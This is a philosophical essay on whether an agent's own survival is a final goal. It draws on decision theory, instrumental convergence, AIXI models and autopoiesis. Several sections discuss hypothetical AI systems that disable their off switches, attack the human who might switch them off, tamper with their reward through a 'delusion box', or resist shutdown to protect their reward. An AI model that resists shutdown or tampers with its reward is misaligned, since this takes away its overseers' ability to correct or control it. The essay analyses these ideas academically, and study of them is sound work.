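# Is an agent's continued existence a final goal?

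## Final goals, self-maintenance and the question between them

A persistence-only agent's sole norm is its own continuation, so its actions go well or badly only according to whether it still exists afterwards. Decision theorists, philosophers of biology and philosophers of action have discussed agents roughly like this, but they disagree about what the description means. On one reading, the agent has survival as its goal, just as another agent might have the goal of winning at chess. On a rival reading, keeping oneself going is a different kind of activity from pursuing an objective. The choice between these readings matters because, according to a well-known argument, having almost any goal leads an agent to seek resources and resist interference.

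Two cases show the difficulty. A computer program draws up plans, estimates the chance that it will still be running in a year under each one, and carries out the plan with the highest chance. When a bacterium's membrane tears, proteins gather at the tear, the cell makes new lipids, and the gap closes. An observer might well say that both are trying to survive, but only the program represents its own survival, as a number it uses to choose between plans. The bacterium stays alive because its proteins respond to the state of the membrane, and nothing in it represents survival. Do both have the goal of surviving, or only the program?

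### Goals and means

A final goal, often called a terminal goal, is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps to achieve another goal. *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, 2016), by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gives the standard illustration, a robot whose sole directive is to fetch coffee. The robot cannot fetch coffee if it is dead, so it has a strong incentive to disable its own off switch. This incentive comes from the directive to fetch coffee and requires no built-in desire to live. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) likewise argues that even a robot otherwise indifferent between life and death must avoid death wherever death would prevent it from achieving its goal.

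Suppose one route gives the robot a 90 per cent chance of delivering the cup and leaves the robot intact, while another gives a 95 per cent chance but wrecks the robot on arrival. If its only goal is to deliver the coffee, the same reasoning leads it to take the second route. It also has no reason to preserve itself after the delivery. In a public exchange with Russell, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Yann LeCun, an AI researcher then at Facebook, said that once the robot has brought the coffee, its self-preservation disappears and its owner can turn it off. LeCun meant this as reassurance about safety, but it also provides a good test of whether a goal is instrumental, because an instrumental goal lapses when its purpose is achieved or when something else serves that purpose better.

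A persistence-only agent has no further goal, such as fetching coffee, that its survival serves, so survival never stops mattering to it and it would not trade survival for anything else. This is the intuitive case for calling survival its final goal. An agent can also value survival both as a final goal and as a means to other goals. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) notes that agents with human-like motives often seem to place some final value on their own survival, but that a designer could build an artificial agent that places none on it and still has instrumental reasons to survive.

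### What decision theory puts in place of the word "goal"

Decision theorists work with a ranking of options, which is more exact than goals. The options include lotteries, which are probability mixtures of outcomes, such as a ticket with a 3/4 chance of a holiday in Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of one in Amsterdam. To find a lottery's expected utility, one assigns each outcome a number, its utility, multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller likes Cardiff best, Amsterdam least, and Bangkok exactly as much as this ticket. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok has utility 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary. If Amsterdam has utility 1 and Cardiff has utility 5, Bangkok has utility 4, and the traveller's choices stay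 the same.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent's preferences fit this pattern whenever they satisfy four axioms. Completeness means that the agent can compare any two options, even ones as different as two more people learning to read and two more people reaching the age of sixty. Transitivity means that preferences do not run in a circle. A traveller in a talk by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (*AGI-08 Talk*, 2009) violates it by preferring Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so wastes time and energy going round and round. Independence means that mixing the same third prospect into two options does not change their ranking, so someone who prefers tea to coffee also prefers a coin toss between tea and water to a coin toss between coffee and water. Continuity means that, given three outcomes, some mixture of the best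 and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one, as the Cardiff ticket is exactly as good as Bangkok.

Continuity is the axiom that people who care about survival are most likely to violate. Someone who would refuse any risk of death, however small, for any prize, however large, violates it because they prefer being alive without the prize to every gamble between being alive with it and being dead. An agent that values only survival doesn't violate continuity in this way, because nothing else counts as a prize to it.

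The theorem shows that one can represent the agent as maximising expected utility, but not that the agent has numbers inside it and consults them. How much this matters depends on what a preference is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a judgement that explains choices, while the "revealed preference" theory popular among economists identifies preferences with the choices themselves, or with dispositions to choose. The planning program has preferences on either account, while the bacterium might have them only on the economists' account.

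Most agents face a series of choices, and the usual model for this is the Markov decision process. At each step, the agent is in some state and picks an action. It then receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. In this model, death is a state that the agent cannot leave and in which it receives no further reward.

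Russell appealed to a model of this kind in the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence*. The robot's only reward comes from fetching the coffee, a human will switch the robot off with probability q, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. If the coffee is worth 1, leaving the human alone is worth 1 − q and pressing the button is worth 1, so the robot presses for any q above zero. Tony Zador, who had written an article with LeCun arguing against such fears, objected that attacking people is risky because they retaliate. One can add this risk to the model as a probability r that the robot loses the coffee by pressing the button, and then the robot presses only if r is smaller than q. Russell answered that his claim was about the model as he defined it. That claim was correct, but it doesn't establish how often the real world resembles the model.

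In this model, death is bad only because the agent forgoes reward. Death scores zero, which is worse than getting a cup of coffee but better than a loss. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also give the switched-off outcome a value of 0. In their game, a robot does best by switching itself off if it expects its planned action to do harm and cannot rely on the human to stop it. For death to be bad in itself, the designer has to write survival into the reward. For example, if the agent gets one point for every step outside the exit state and no other reward, its total is the number of steps it survives.

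### Instrumental convergence

Omohundro generalised the coffee-style argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which appeared in a conference volume the following year. By "drives" he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will tend to

- model their own operation and improve themselves;
- clarify their goals and represent them as a utility function;
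- approximate rational economic behaviour;
- protect the utility function from modification, and the system that measures utility from corruption;
- protect themselves from harm;
- acquire resources and use them efficiently.

In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he later sorted the drives into four groups (self-protection, resource acquisition, efficiency and self-improvement) and explicitly called them instrumental subgoals. His running example is a robot that values only winning games of chess. It resists being unplugged because it could then win no more games. It seeks money because money would buy chess books and tutors. If its owners tried to make it value checkers as well, it would resist that too, because it would then play less chess.

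Bostrom named the thesis. He argues that attaining certain instrumental values would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists five: self-preservation, goal-content integrity (keeping one's present final goals), cognitive enhancement, technological perfection and resource acquisition. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological tug. He points out that nobody has a drive to fill in a tax return, although doing so is a fairly convergent instrumental goal for people in modern societies.

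Bostrom's qualifications are easily lost in retelling. He writes about many agents and a wide range of goals, not all, and his argument for self-preservation starts from a final goal "that extends some way into the future". Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, likewise write that instrumental goals will "often" coincide, and they mention exceptions. For instance, an agent might change its own goals so that it always honours contracts, because others will then make deals with it.

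A more basic limit is that the thesis takes a final goal as given. Omohundro opened his talk by defining an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to achieve it, and added that he did not care what the goal was. Bostrom's thesis is likewise not tied to a particular final goal. It predicts the means an agent will use to pursue its goal, but does not help decide whether a particular thing, such as a bacterium, has a final goal. Bostrom comes closest to that question when he remarks in passing that an agent may "have" a set of motivations only if they are functionally integrated with its decision processes. The planning program easily meets this condition, but it is hard to say what a bacterium's decision processes would be.

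### Self-maintenance, precariousness and viability

Self-maintenance is activity by which a system preserves the conditions for its own existence. In many bacteria, this activity is a cycle. The membrane keeps charged particles at different concentrations on its two sides, the cell uses that difference to make its chemical fuel, the fuel powers the enzymes that build lipids, and the lipids become part of the membrane. Theorists use the term autopoiesis for an organisation that continually produces its own components and boundary in this way. The cell's survival consists in the whole cycle continuing, and no step in the cycle has survival as its target.

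Such a system is precarious, meaning it would cease to exist if its own activity stopped. A stone is not precarious, because it lasts without doing anything. The planning program is an awkward case, because a power company and some technicians keep its server running, and they would probably do so for a while even if the program stopped scoring plans. The program's activity may help it survive, but its existence does not consist of that activity in the way a growing cell's existence consists of its metabolism. The program therefore represents its survival but is not precarious, and the reverse is true of the bacterium. Much of the disagreement is about which of these features matters for having survival as a goal.

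The viability region of a system is the set of states in which it can go on existing. For a bacterium, this means limits on temperature, acidity, salt, stored energy and other variables, outside which the cell dies. A cell in the middle of the region is no more alive than one near the edge, though it may well be safer. A viability region therefore does not by itself give a system a reason to prefer one state inside it to another. A utility function, by contrast, can rank every state against every other, so an agent that maximises one has a reason to move from a good state to a slightly better one.

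### The argument under examination

With these terms in place, the argument that a persistence-only agent would seek resources and guard its goals is short:

1. The agent's only norm is its own persistence.
2. A sole norm is a final goal.
3. Agents with final goals have convergent instrumental goals.
4. So this agent has convergent instrumental goals.

Premise 3 is stronger than anything Bostrom claims, so a defender has to show that persistence is one of the many final goals for which the usual means are useful. That looks plausible, since persistence extends into the future and energy and spare parts help with it. Self-preservation drops off Bostrom's list of means because it is already this agent's end. The conclusion therefore concerns the remaining four, above all resource acquisition and goal-content integrity. How strongly a goal pushes an agent toward such means can also be calculated.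 In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to work out what follows if an agent's desires are picked at random. He finds biases that fall well short of guarantees, including one toward choices that leave less to chance and another toward preserving the agent's desires.

Those who hold the decision-theoretic view accept all three premises. They regard the persistence-only agent as a survival maximiser, which chooses whatever makes its survival most probable or its expected time alive longest. On their view, it differs from the chess robot only in what it values.

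Theorists of self-producing systems reject premise 2. They treat persistence as a constitutive norm, a standard that applies to a thing because meeting it is part of being that kind of thing. A bacterium that fails to maintain itself soon stops being a bacterium, whereas a chess robot can lose every game and still be a chess robot. On this view, the bacterium's norm is therefore unlike a goal, which an agent can have and fail to reach.

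The middle view accepts premise 2 in a loose sense but disputes premise 3. Its defenders grant that survival is an end, in that the system's activity is for the sake of survival, but deny that it is a represented objective, meaning a goal that the agent encodes and uses to compare options. The usual argument for convergence relies on such comparisons. For example, the chess robot seeks money for tutors because it scores a future with them higher than one without. If "final goal" means an end in premise 2 and a represented objective in premise 3, the argument equivocates.

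Premise 1 is true of the persistence-only agent by definition, so none of the three camps needs to deny it. But "its own persistence" could refer to a body, a running process, a pattern that copies share, or a set of values. Bostrom suggests that for software able to duplicate itself and swap memories, continuity of goals might be a key aspect of survival. If so, a persistence-only agent of this kind would protect its goals as part of surviving, whether or not premise 3 is true.

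## The case that survival is simply the agent's final goal

Decision theorists don't need a theory of what goals are to defend the premise that if an agent has only one norm, that norm is a final goal. They can write down the preferences of an agent whose only norm is to persist and check whether they have the same form as a chess robot's. If they do, anyone who says that the chess robot has a final goal but the other agent doesn't must explain the difference.

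### A utility function with two values

Suppose an agent ranks outcomes only by whether it exists in them. All the outcomes in which it exists are then equally good, all the others are equally bad, and its utility function needs only two values: 1 for existing and 0 for not existing. If an option leaves the agent in existence with probability p, the option's expected utility is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

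If existing has utility 1 and not existing has utility 0, expected utility is the probability of survival. Karni, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2022), in *David Schmeidler's contributions to decision theory*, call the choice of 1 and 0 for a pair of outcomes "a standard normalization". Any other pair of numbers would lead to the same choices, as long as existing gets the higher one.

An agent that prefers existing to not existing needs no separate preference for higher chances of survival. Suppose it must choose between an 80 per cent chance and a 60 per cent chance. The two options can be matched so that both preserve the agent in 60 cases out of 100, both destroy it in 20, and only the 80 per cent option preserves it in the other 20. Under the independence axiom, the agent ignores the cases in which the options agree, so it prefers the 80 per cent option. Completeness and transitivity hold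 because the agent is comparing numbers, and continuity holds because survival is the only thing it values. On this view, survival is a complete final goal, just as winning is for a robot that cares only about winning tomorrow's chess game. The robot has the same utility function, with "win" in place of "exist".

An observer can also infer a persistence-only agent's beliefs from its choices. The calculation took the probabilities as given, but in the version of the theory that Leonard Savage published in 1954, an observer infers them from the agent's bets. This works only if the prize is worth the same to the agent whichever event occurs. Karni and colleagues recount a counterexample that Robert Aumann put to Savage in a letter. A man's wife faces a dangerous operation, and he thinks her chances are even. He may still prefer a $100 bet on her survival to a $100 bet on a coin toss, because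 the money would be worth little to him without her. A persistence-only agent meets Savage's condition because it values only its own existence, and values it equally in all circumstances. To find out how dangerous it thinks a bridge is, an observer can look for the lottery between life and death that it finds exactly as good as crossing. If that lottery gives a 70 per cent chance of life, the agent thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of getting across.

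### Alive at a date, or alive for a long time

The two-valued function doesn't specify when the agent must exist. An agent that exists tomorrow may not exist in a thousand years, so its designer has to decide which times count. Researchers who write survival down as an objective have made different choices about this.

Some agents maximise the probability of surviving to a given time horizon. Yoshida (2016), in *On Reward Function for Survival*, gives a simulated agent a body with variables such as energy and water. The agent is alive while these variables stay within a viability region, and its objective is to maximise the probability of being alive at every step up to the horizon. *Theory of Dynamic Portfolio Choice for Survival Under Uncertainty* (1995) uses an infinite horizon. Its investor must withdraw a minimum sum to live on in every period, and divides the remaining wealth between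 a safe and a risky asset to maximise the chance of never running short.

Others maximise expected discounted time alive. *Economic Survival Under Uncertainty* (1986), a talk at Bell Labs, concerned a very similar investor, who must pay out a constant sum, fails when the capital reaches zero, and maximises the expected discounted time to failure. In a model with separate periods, this score is the sum of the probabilities of being alive in each period, each multiplied by a discount factor once for every period of delay. With a discount factor of 0.9, each period counts 90 per cent as much as the one before.

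These objectives can favour different policies. Suppose policy A carries an immediate 10 per cent risk of death but is safe for ever afterwards, while policy B is safe for 30 periods and then fatal. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent certain to live for ever would score 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Policy A gives a 90 per cent chance of that total, which is worth 9.0. Policy B gives the part of the total from the first 30 periods, which is 10 × (1 − 0.9³⁰), or about 9.6. An agent that maximises the discounted total therefore chooses B, even though B is certain to kill it, while an agent that maximises its long-run probability of survival chooses A.

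| Objective | Policy A | Policy B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of being alive after 20 periods | 0.9 | 1 | B |
| Probability of being alive after 40 periods | 0.9 | 0 | A |
| Probability of living for ever | 0.9 | 0 | A |
| Discounted time alive, discount factor 0.9 | 9.0 | 9.6 | B |
| Discounted time alive, discount factor 0.95 | 18.0 | 15.7 | A |

Two agents with the same kind of objective can disagree if they have different horizons or discount factors. The discounting agent switches to A once its discount factor rises above about 0.926. Discounting at 0.9 has the same effect on its choices as believing that it faces an extra 10 per cent chance of dying in every period, whatever it does. An agent that believed this would put its chance of lasting 30 periods at 4 per cent, so it would hardly care what policy B does to it after that.

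The probability of living for ever is also an awkward objective because it can ignore large differences in expected lifespan. An agent's hazard is its probability of ceasing to exist in a given period if it has lasted until then. An agent with a constant hazard of 1 per cent lasts 100 periods on average, and one with a hazard of 50 per cent lasts two. Both are certain to die eventually, so an agent that cares only about living for ever has no reason to prefer the lower hazard. Sinn (2003), in *Weber's Law and the Biological Evolution of Risk Preferences*, makes the same point about populations, which all die out eventually if each one's chance of surviving a generation stays below 1 by some fixed margin.

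A designer who has settled on a horizon may still build an agent whose goal differs slightly from surviving to that horizon. The probability of surviving many steps is a product of one-step probabilities, and logarithms turn products into sums. Yoshida therefore rewards the agent at each step with the logarithm of its probability of surviving that step. In his experiment, an agent on a three-by-three grid lost battery charge as it moved, regained some by eating one kind of object and halved its chance of survival by eating another. It learned to survive using this reward. But the total reward is only a lower bound on the logarithm of the survival probability, and the plan with the higher reward can have the lower chance of survival. Suppose one plan gives a 50 per cent chance of survival, while another gives 99 per cent or 5 per cent depending on a coin toss. The coin-toss plan gives a better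 overall chance, 52 per cent, but its average logarithm is about −1.5, against −0.7 for the other plan. An agent that maximises Yoshida's reward therefore chooses the plan with the 50 per cent chance.

"Survival" is therefore a family of goals. This hardly weakens the decision-theoretic case, because "winning at chess" is a family too. A robot could maximise its number of wins, its share of wins or its chance of one title. But someone who says only that an agent's norm is to persist has not yet said what the agent would do. Biology does not determine which survival goal an agent has, either. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, discusses a model by Ronald Balvers and Arnab Acharya in which individuals maximise expected lifetime. He notes that this criterion would suit individuals who produce offspring at a constant rate throughout their lives, in a population that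 is not growing.

### The survival agent

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) compared a survival maximiser with agents that have other goals. They modelled them all on AIXI, an idealised agent proposed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every environment that a program could produce, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No real computer could run it, but its simple definition makes it useful for theory.

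In Ring and Orseau's version, the agent's code is part of the environment, which can read and overwrite it. Their survival agent gets a utility of 1 at each step where its code is identical to the original and 0 otherwise, and it sums these utilities over a fixed number of future steps. If unchanged code is the right criterion of survival, the agent therefore maximises time alive, with a cut-off instead of a discount factor. It chooses actions by the same rule as the reward-seeking agent and looks equally far ahead. The two differ only in their utility functions, as one would expect on the decision-theoretic view.

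The survival agent benefits from exploring, because it can avoid dangers that it understands. But Ring and Orseau argue that it will stop exploring in some environments. In their example, action 1 is harmless, while action 0 makes the environment delete the agent's code for one step and then restore it. Once the agent considers it likely enough that it is in this environment, it never takes action 0 again. If action 0 later became harmless, or even became the best protection against some greater danger, the agent would not find out.

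They also argue that a reward-seeking agent can end up behaving exactly like the survival agent. They give it a "delusion box", a device that lets it alter its observations, including its reward signal, before they reach it. A reward-seeking agent sets the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. It can then gain nothing more, but it can lose the arrangement if something changes its code. The argument rests on some special conditions:

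- The agent's code can only be the original or a "simpleton" program, which always takes the same action and makes the box show a reward of 0.
- The box can fake the reward while passing on all other information, so the agent does not blind itself by cheating.
- The agents already know how their environment works and act optimally in it.

Under these conditions, the reward is 1 when the code is intact and 0 when the simpleton has replaced it. This is the survival agent's utility function, apart from a lag of one step. Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" with "arguments" rather than as theorems with proofs. They expect a learning agent would come to behave the same way, but they do not prove it.

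Much of the argument depends on the condition about the simpleton. If someone could instead replace the agent's code with a different program that also kept the box at 1, the reward would continue, so the reward-seeking agent would have no reason to resist. The survival agent would still resist as strongly as before. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by a looser argument. If an AI could one day tamper with its own reward, it would acquire "a strong self-preservation goal" and try to secure its electricity and spare parts and to stop humans from turning it off. In that argument, survival is clearly a means to reward.

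Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent does not turn into a survival agent. It tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can, and faking its own observations would not help with that. Survival is necessary for this goal, because the agent needs intact code to learn, but it is not sufficient, because the agent can have intact code and learn nothing. This is what one would expect if survival were an instrumental goal. The survival agent, by contrast, needs only intact code to succeed.

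### Death as a reward of zero

An ordinary reward-seeking agent also has an attitude to death. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) worked out where this attitude comes from in AIXI. The probabilities AIXI assigns to its possible next observations need not add up to 1. After some action, it might give one observation 70 per cent and another 20 per cent, leaving 10 per cent unassigned. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 10 per cent as AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying, meaning that it receives no more observations and takes no more actions.

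They then prove that a reward-maximising agent behaves exactly as if the missing probability led to a death state with a reward of 0, even though its design nowhere states that value. This is because expected reward is a sum of rewards multiplied by probabilities, and leaving a term out of a sum has the same effect as adding a zero.

Whether a reward of 0 is good or bad depends on the other rewards. Martin and colleagues prove two results about an agent that knows its environment. If its rewards are never negative and it has some action with positive value, it avoids any action that leads to certain, immediate death. If its rewards are all negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. They suggest that designers might use the second result to build an agent that destroys itself once it is competent enough to do so, though they concede that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous.

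*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example in which death is only a risk. At each step, an agent can take a safe action that gives a reward of 1, or a dangerous action that gives a reward of 2 but has a 50 per cent chance of killing the agent before it receives the reward. Rewards at successive steps are weighted by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, while always choosing the dangerous action is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3, so the agent chooses the safe action. Subtracting 3 from both rewards makes them −2 for the safe action and −1 for the dangerous one. The totals become −2 and −1/3, so the agent chooses the dangerous action.

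Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally doesn't change an agent's choices, just as rescaling the utilities of Cardiff and Amsterdam didn't change the traveller's. It changes them here because death stays at 0 while every other reward falls. If the designer included death as a state in the model and subtracted 3 from its reward too, the agent would keep playing safe.

A survival goal does not depend on the reward scale in this way. If existing has a utility of 1 and not existing has a utility of 0, subtracting 3 from both gives −2 and −3, so existing is still better by 1. Ring and Orseau's survival agent takes no account of rewards, so no shift in them could make it seek death. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, the ordinary agent takes the dangerous action once its reward exceeds 3, while a survival agent refuses however large the reward. The decision-theoretic view can therefore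 distinguish a survival maximiser, which avoids death whatever its other rewards are, from an ordinary agent, which avoids death only because those rewards are high enough.

A designer who uses rewards to make an agent pursue survival can still get the rewards wrong. Suppose the agent gets 1 point for each step alive and 0 for death. If the designer subtracts 2 from the reward for living but forgets to change the reward for death, each step alive earns −1 and the agent does better by dying. Yoshida's rewards could create a similar problem because they are logarithms of probabilities, which are never positive. They work in his derivation because he sums them over all the steps to the horizon, without stopping at death. The problem also arises in robotics, where *HuMBLE* (2026), a paper on teaching robots to move, adds a constant positive reward at every time step. This discourages the robot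 from ending an episode early and helps keep its total reward positive. The robot also earns reward for following commands, so it isn't a persistence-only agent.

Having survival as a goal does not make an agent good at surviving. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying falls towards zero along the course of action it takes, even if that course is risky, because it only observes histories in which it has survived. Suppose an agent starts out thinking it equally likely that its world is safe and that it faces a 10 per cent chance of death at every step. After surviving 20 steps, it gives the dangerous world a probability of only about 11 per cent, and only its own death could prove that the world is not safe. A survival maximiser that learned like AIXI would grow careless about risks it had already run, though it would continue to avoid dangers it had never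 tried, such as jumping off a cliff.

Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the missing probability means death. Some of the hypotheses that AIXI considers stop making predictions, so the missing probability could equally well represent ignorance, and they know of no strong argument that it tends to match the chance of dying. They also point out that anyone who reads it as death and lets the agent have any utility function must assign utilities to histories that end. A persistence-only agent's goal consists entirely of the difference between those utilities and the utilities of continuing.

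### Self-preservation as a foundation for rational choice

Karni and Schmeidler (1986), in *Self-preservation as a foundation of rational behavior under risk*, derived expected utility from survival rather than from the usual axioms about rational preference. As Robson describes their model, an individual chooses a gamble over wealth in each period, dies if its wealth falls to zero or below, and maximises its probability of surviving to the end. The individual then evaluates gambles as the expected utility theorem requires.

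Working backwards from the last period shows why. Let V(w) be the individual's highest possible chance of reaching the end when its wealth is w. If a gamble leads to a wealth of 1 with probability 1/4 and a wealth of 5 with probability 3/4, the individual's chance of reaching the end is 1/4 × V(1) + 3/4 × V(5). This is an expected utility, with V as the utility function for wealth.

Suppose the individual is certain to lose 2 units before the end and faces no other threat. V is then 1 for any wealth above 2 and 0 otherwise. With 3 units, the individual refuses a coin toss between 1 and 5, because it would survive for certain without the toss. With 2 units, it accepts a coin toss between 0 and 4, because it would die for certain without the toss. Neither toss changes its average wealth. Its attitude to risk depends on whether it already has enough to survive, and it values wealth only as a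 means of staying alive.

This result fits the decision-theoretic view, because it shows how an agent that cares only about survival can have a consistent attitude to every gamble over wealth. But it can't show that a thing that keeps itself alive must be maximising anything, because the model assumes from the start that the individual maximises a probability, and derives the form of its evaluation of gambles from that assumption. Sinn describes the starting point differently, writing that Karni and Schmeidler, like McAfee in a 1984 paper, derived expected utility from the goal of maximising life expectancy and a principle of self-preservation. Maximising life expectancy and maximising the probability of surviving to a fixed end are both survival goals, but they can favour different gambles.

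### Whether survival is the only goal

Freestone, in *There is only one goal or drive*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Bostrom has ends and means the wrong way round. In his view, a machine built to make paperclips has to keep itself going before it can make any, so self-perpetuation is the real final goal, and other goals appear only insofar as they serve it. His main example is a bacterium that lives in the light organ of the Hawaiian bobtail squid. The bacteria release a signalling protein and start to glow when it reaches a high concentration, which happens when they crowd together inside the squid. The glow hides the squid from predators below, and the squid feeds the bacteria. Freestone thinks it would be backward to treat the bacteria's self-perpetuation as a by-product of the glowing.

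That is reasonable for the bacteria, but the general argument treats a precondition as a purpose. Chess players have to breathe to play, but breathing isn't the aim of chess. The coffee robot that takes the 95 per cent route has to exist until it delivers the cup, but it gives up its existence to make the delivery. Freestone admits that his principle, that things which fail to perpetuate themselves tend to vanish, is tautological, and he doubts that goals exist in the strict sense. The principle helps predict which things will last, but not what any of them is pursuing now. When one commenter objected that many people want sex without offspring, Freestone replied that humans would start to disappear if enough people behaved that way, which may be true but doesn't change what those people want.

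Sinn also starts from evolution, but he does not infer that individuals aim at survival. He gives survival strict priority over growth in natural selection, because a population with a 1 per cent risk of extinction in each generation has less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting 500 generations, however fast it grows. In his account, evolution gave people "surrogate or instrumental preferences" such as hunger, thirst and the wish to avoid pain, and people act on these without thinking about what they are for. Some of these preferences now do harm, as when people overeat. If Sinn is right, people are not persistence-only agents, even though natural selection has favoured survival throughout their ancestry. The decision-theoretic case is compatible with this, because it requires only one possible agent that ranks its options by its own survival, and the program that scores plans by its chance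 of still running in a year is such an agent.

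## The case that self-maintenance is not a goal

Theorists who deny that self-maintenance is a goal start from cells, such as a bacterium that repairs its torn membrane. Nobody wrote a goal into the bacterium, whereas a program that scores plans by its own chance of still running in a year has survival as a goal because someone wrote it in. These theorists ask what kind of organisation keeps a cell in existence, and whether describing that organisation requires mentioning an aim.

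### Self-production without purpose

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the word "autopoiesis", literally self-production, in the early 1970s. They defined an autopoietic system as a network of processes that produce components, which keep regenerating the network through their interactions and mark the system off from its surroundings as a unit. A cell fits the definition, but a car factory does not, because it makes cars and not its own walls and machines. The *Encyclopaedia Autopoietica*, an online compendium of the field's terms, calls systems like the factory allopoietic, because their operation results in something other than the maintenance of their own organisation.

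Maturana and Varela called living things "autopoietic machines" and considered them purposeless. As García-Valdecasas (2021) explains in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, they distinguished the causes and effects inside a system from the vocabulary an observer uses to describe it. Purposes, they wrote, "belong to the domain of our discourse about our actions". Someone who watches a cell close a tear may say that the new lipids are there to save it. This may help her keep track of what she sees, but the chemistry would be the same if nobody described it. In *Dispensability of Teleonomy* (1980), Maturana and Varela concluded that biologists can understand living organisation without teleology (explanation by purpose) or teleonomy (the apparent purposefulness of living things).

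On this early view, a bacterium has no norm, because "success" and "failure" are also the observer's words, so it is not an example of a persistence-only agent.

### A norm in self-production

The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in the 1960s that metabolism brings purpose into nature. Unlike a stone, an organism keeps replacing its matter, so only its form lasts, and only while the replacement continues. Barandiaran and Egbert (2013), in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, quote Jonas's conclusion about the organism: "'To be' is its intrinsic goal."

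Jonas did use the word "goal", but he meant something different from a chess robot's goal, because an organism's existence consists in the activity that keeps it going.

Varela came to accept this position. In a 2002 article published after his death, he and Andreas Weber argued that life has an intrinsic teleology and that an organism's basic purpose is to maintain itself. On their view, other things get their value from this purpose. A sugar molecule is food for a bacterium whose metabolism can use it, though nothing in the molecule's structure makes it good or bad. The norm is constitutive, meaning that it consists of whatever has to happen for the organism to keep producing itself.

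The disagreement between Varela's early and late views continues between two schools that descend from his work. *Living systems*, a paper on these schools, compares Maturana's autopoietic approach with the enactive approach, which treats perception and thought as activities of a self-maintaining body. The schools disagree about whether biologists need the language of purpose. So some of those who deny that self-maintenance is a goal think organisms have no purposes at all, while others think they have a special kind of purpose.

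### Better and worse ways of being alive

If an organism's only standard is that its self-production continues, it either meets the standard or fails it for good. In 2005 the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo objected that bare autopoiesis therefore does not allow for degrees. A person who falls off a cliff meets the standard fully until she hits the ground, because her heart still beats and her cells still make their components. A hungry or sick animal also meets it fully, because it is still alive.

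Di Paolo's argument depends on the difference between conservation and active homeostasis. An organisation can last because the system acts to preserve it, or simply because nothing has broken it yet. When a bacterium drifts into fresh water, water flows in and the pressure inside rises. If the cell wall is strong enough, the cell survives without responding, which is conservation. Many bacteria also have channels that open when the membrane stretches and let dissolved substances out, which lowers the pressure. This is active homeostasis, because the cell responds to a change in its own condition and counteracts it. Maturana and Varela had written that autopoietic (self-producing) systems subordinate all their changes to maintaining their organisation, which suggests active regulation, but self-production guarantees only conservation. A purely autopoietic cell might thrive for years in a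 stable pond and then die in the first drought without responding to it.

Di Paolo therefore added a further capacity, adaptivity. In the definition that Barandiaran and Egbert quote from him, an adaptive system can do the following, at least in some circumstances:

- When its state is close enough to the boundary of its viability region, it responds differently to changes that carry it towards the boundary and changes that carry it away.
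- Its response slows or reverses the movement towards the boundary, so that it does not cross.

Barandiaran and Egbert imagine a cell that bursts above 57°C because it can no longer get rid of its waste fast enough. Suppose one such cell is at 50°C and warming by 2 degrees a minute, while another is at 55°C and cooling by 1 degree a minute. The cooling cell is nearer the limit, but the warming cell will burst in three and a half minutes if nothing changes. If it is adaptive, it responds to the warming, perhaps by swimming to cooler water. So although both cells are alive, the warming one is doing worse, and its behaviour reflects this while it can still recover.

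If an agent values only its own persistence, its utility function has two values, one for surviving and one for not surviving, which makes it as all-or-nothing as bare autopoiesis. Decision theorists get gradations from the probability of survival, but Di Paolo's cell needs only a mechanism that reacts one way to warming and another to cooling.

### Three claimed differences from an objective

Theorists in this tradition contrast a norm like the cell's with an objective like the planning program's in three ways, which they often don't distinguish from one another.

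Barandiaran and Egbert mainly stress a difference in where the norm comes from. The planning program aims at survival because a programmer chose that aim. They call such norms derived, and point out that the same object can be broken for one use and fine for another. The bacterium's norm comes from its own activity. It exists only while its metabolism runs, so some temperatures are bad for it regardless of what anyone wants from it. Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, apply the same contrast to AI. In supervised learning, people set the standard of success by labeling examples, and a system learns to reproduce the labels. The system cannot determine whether it has met the standard until people tell it.

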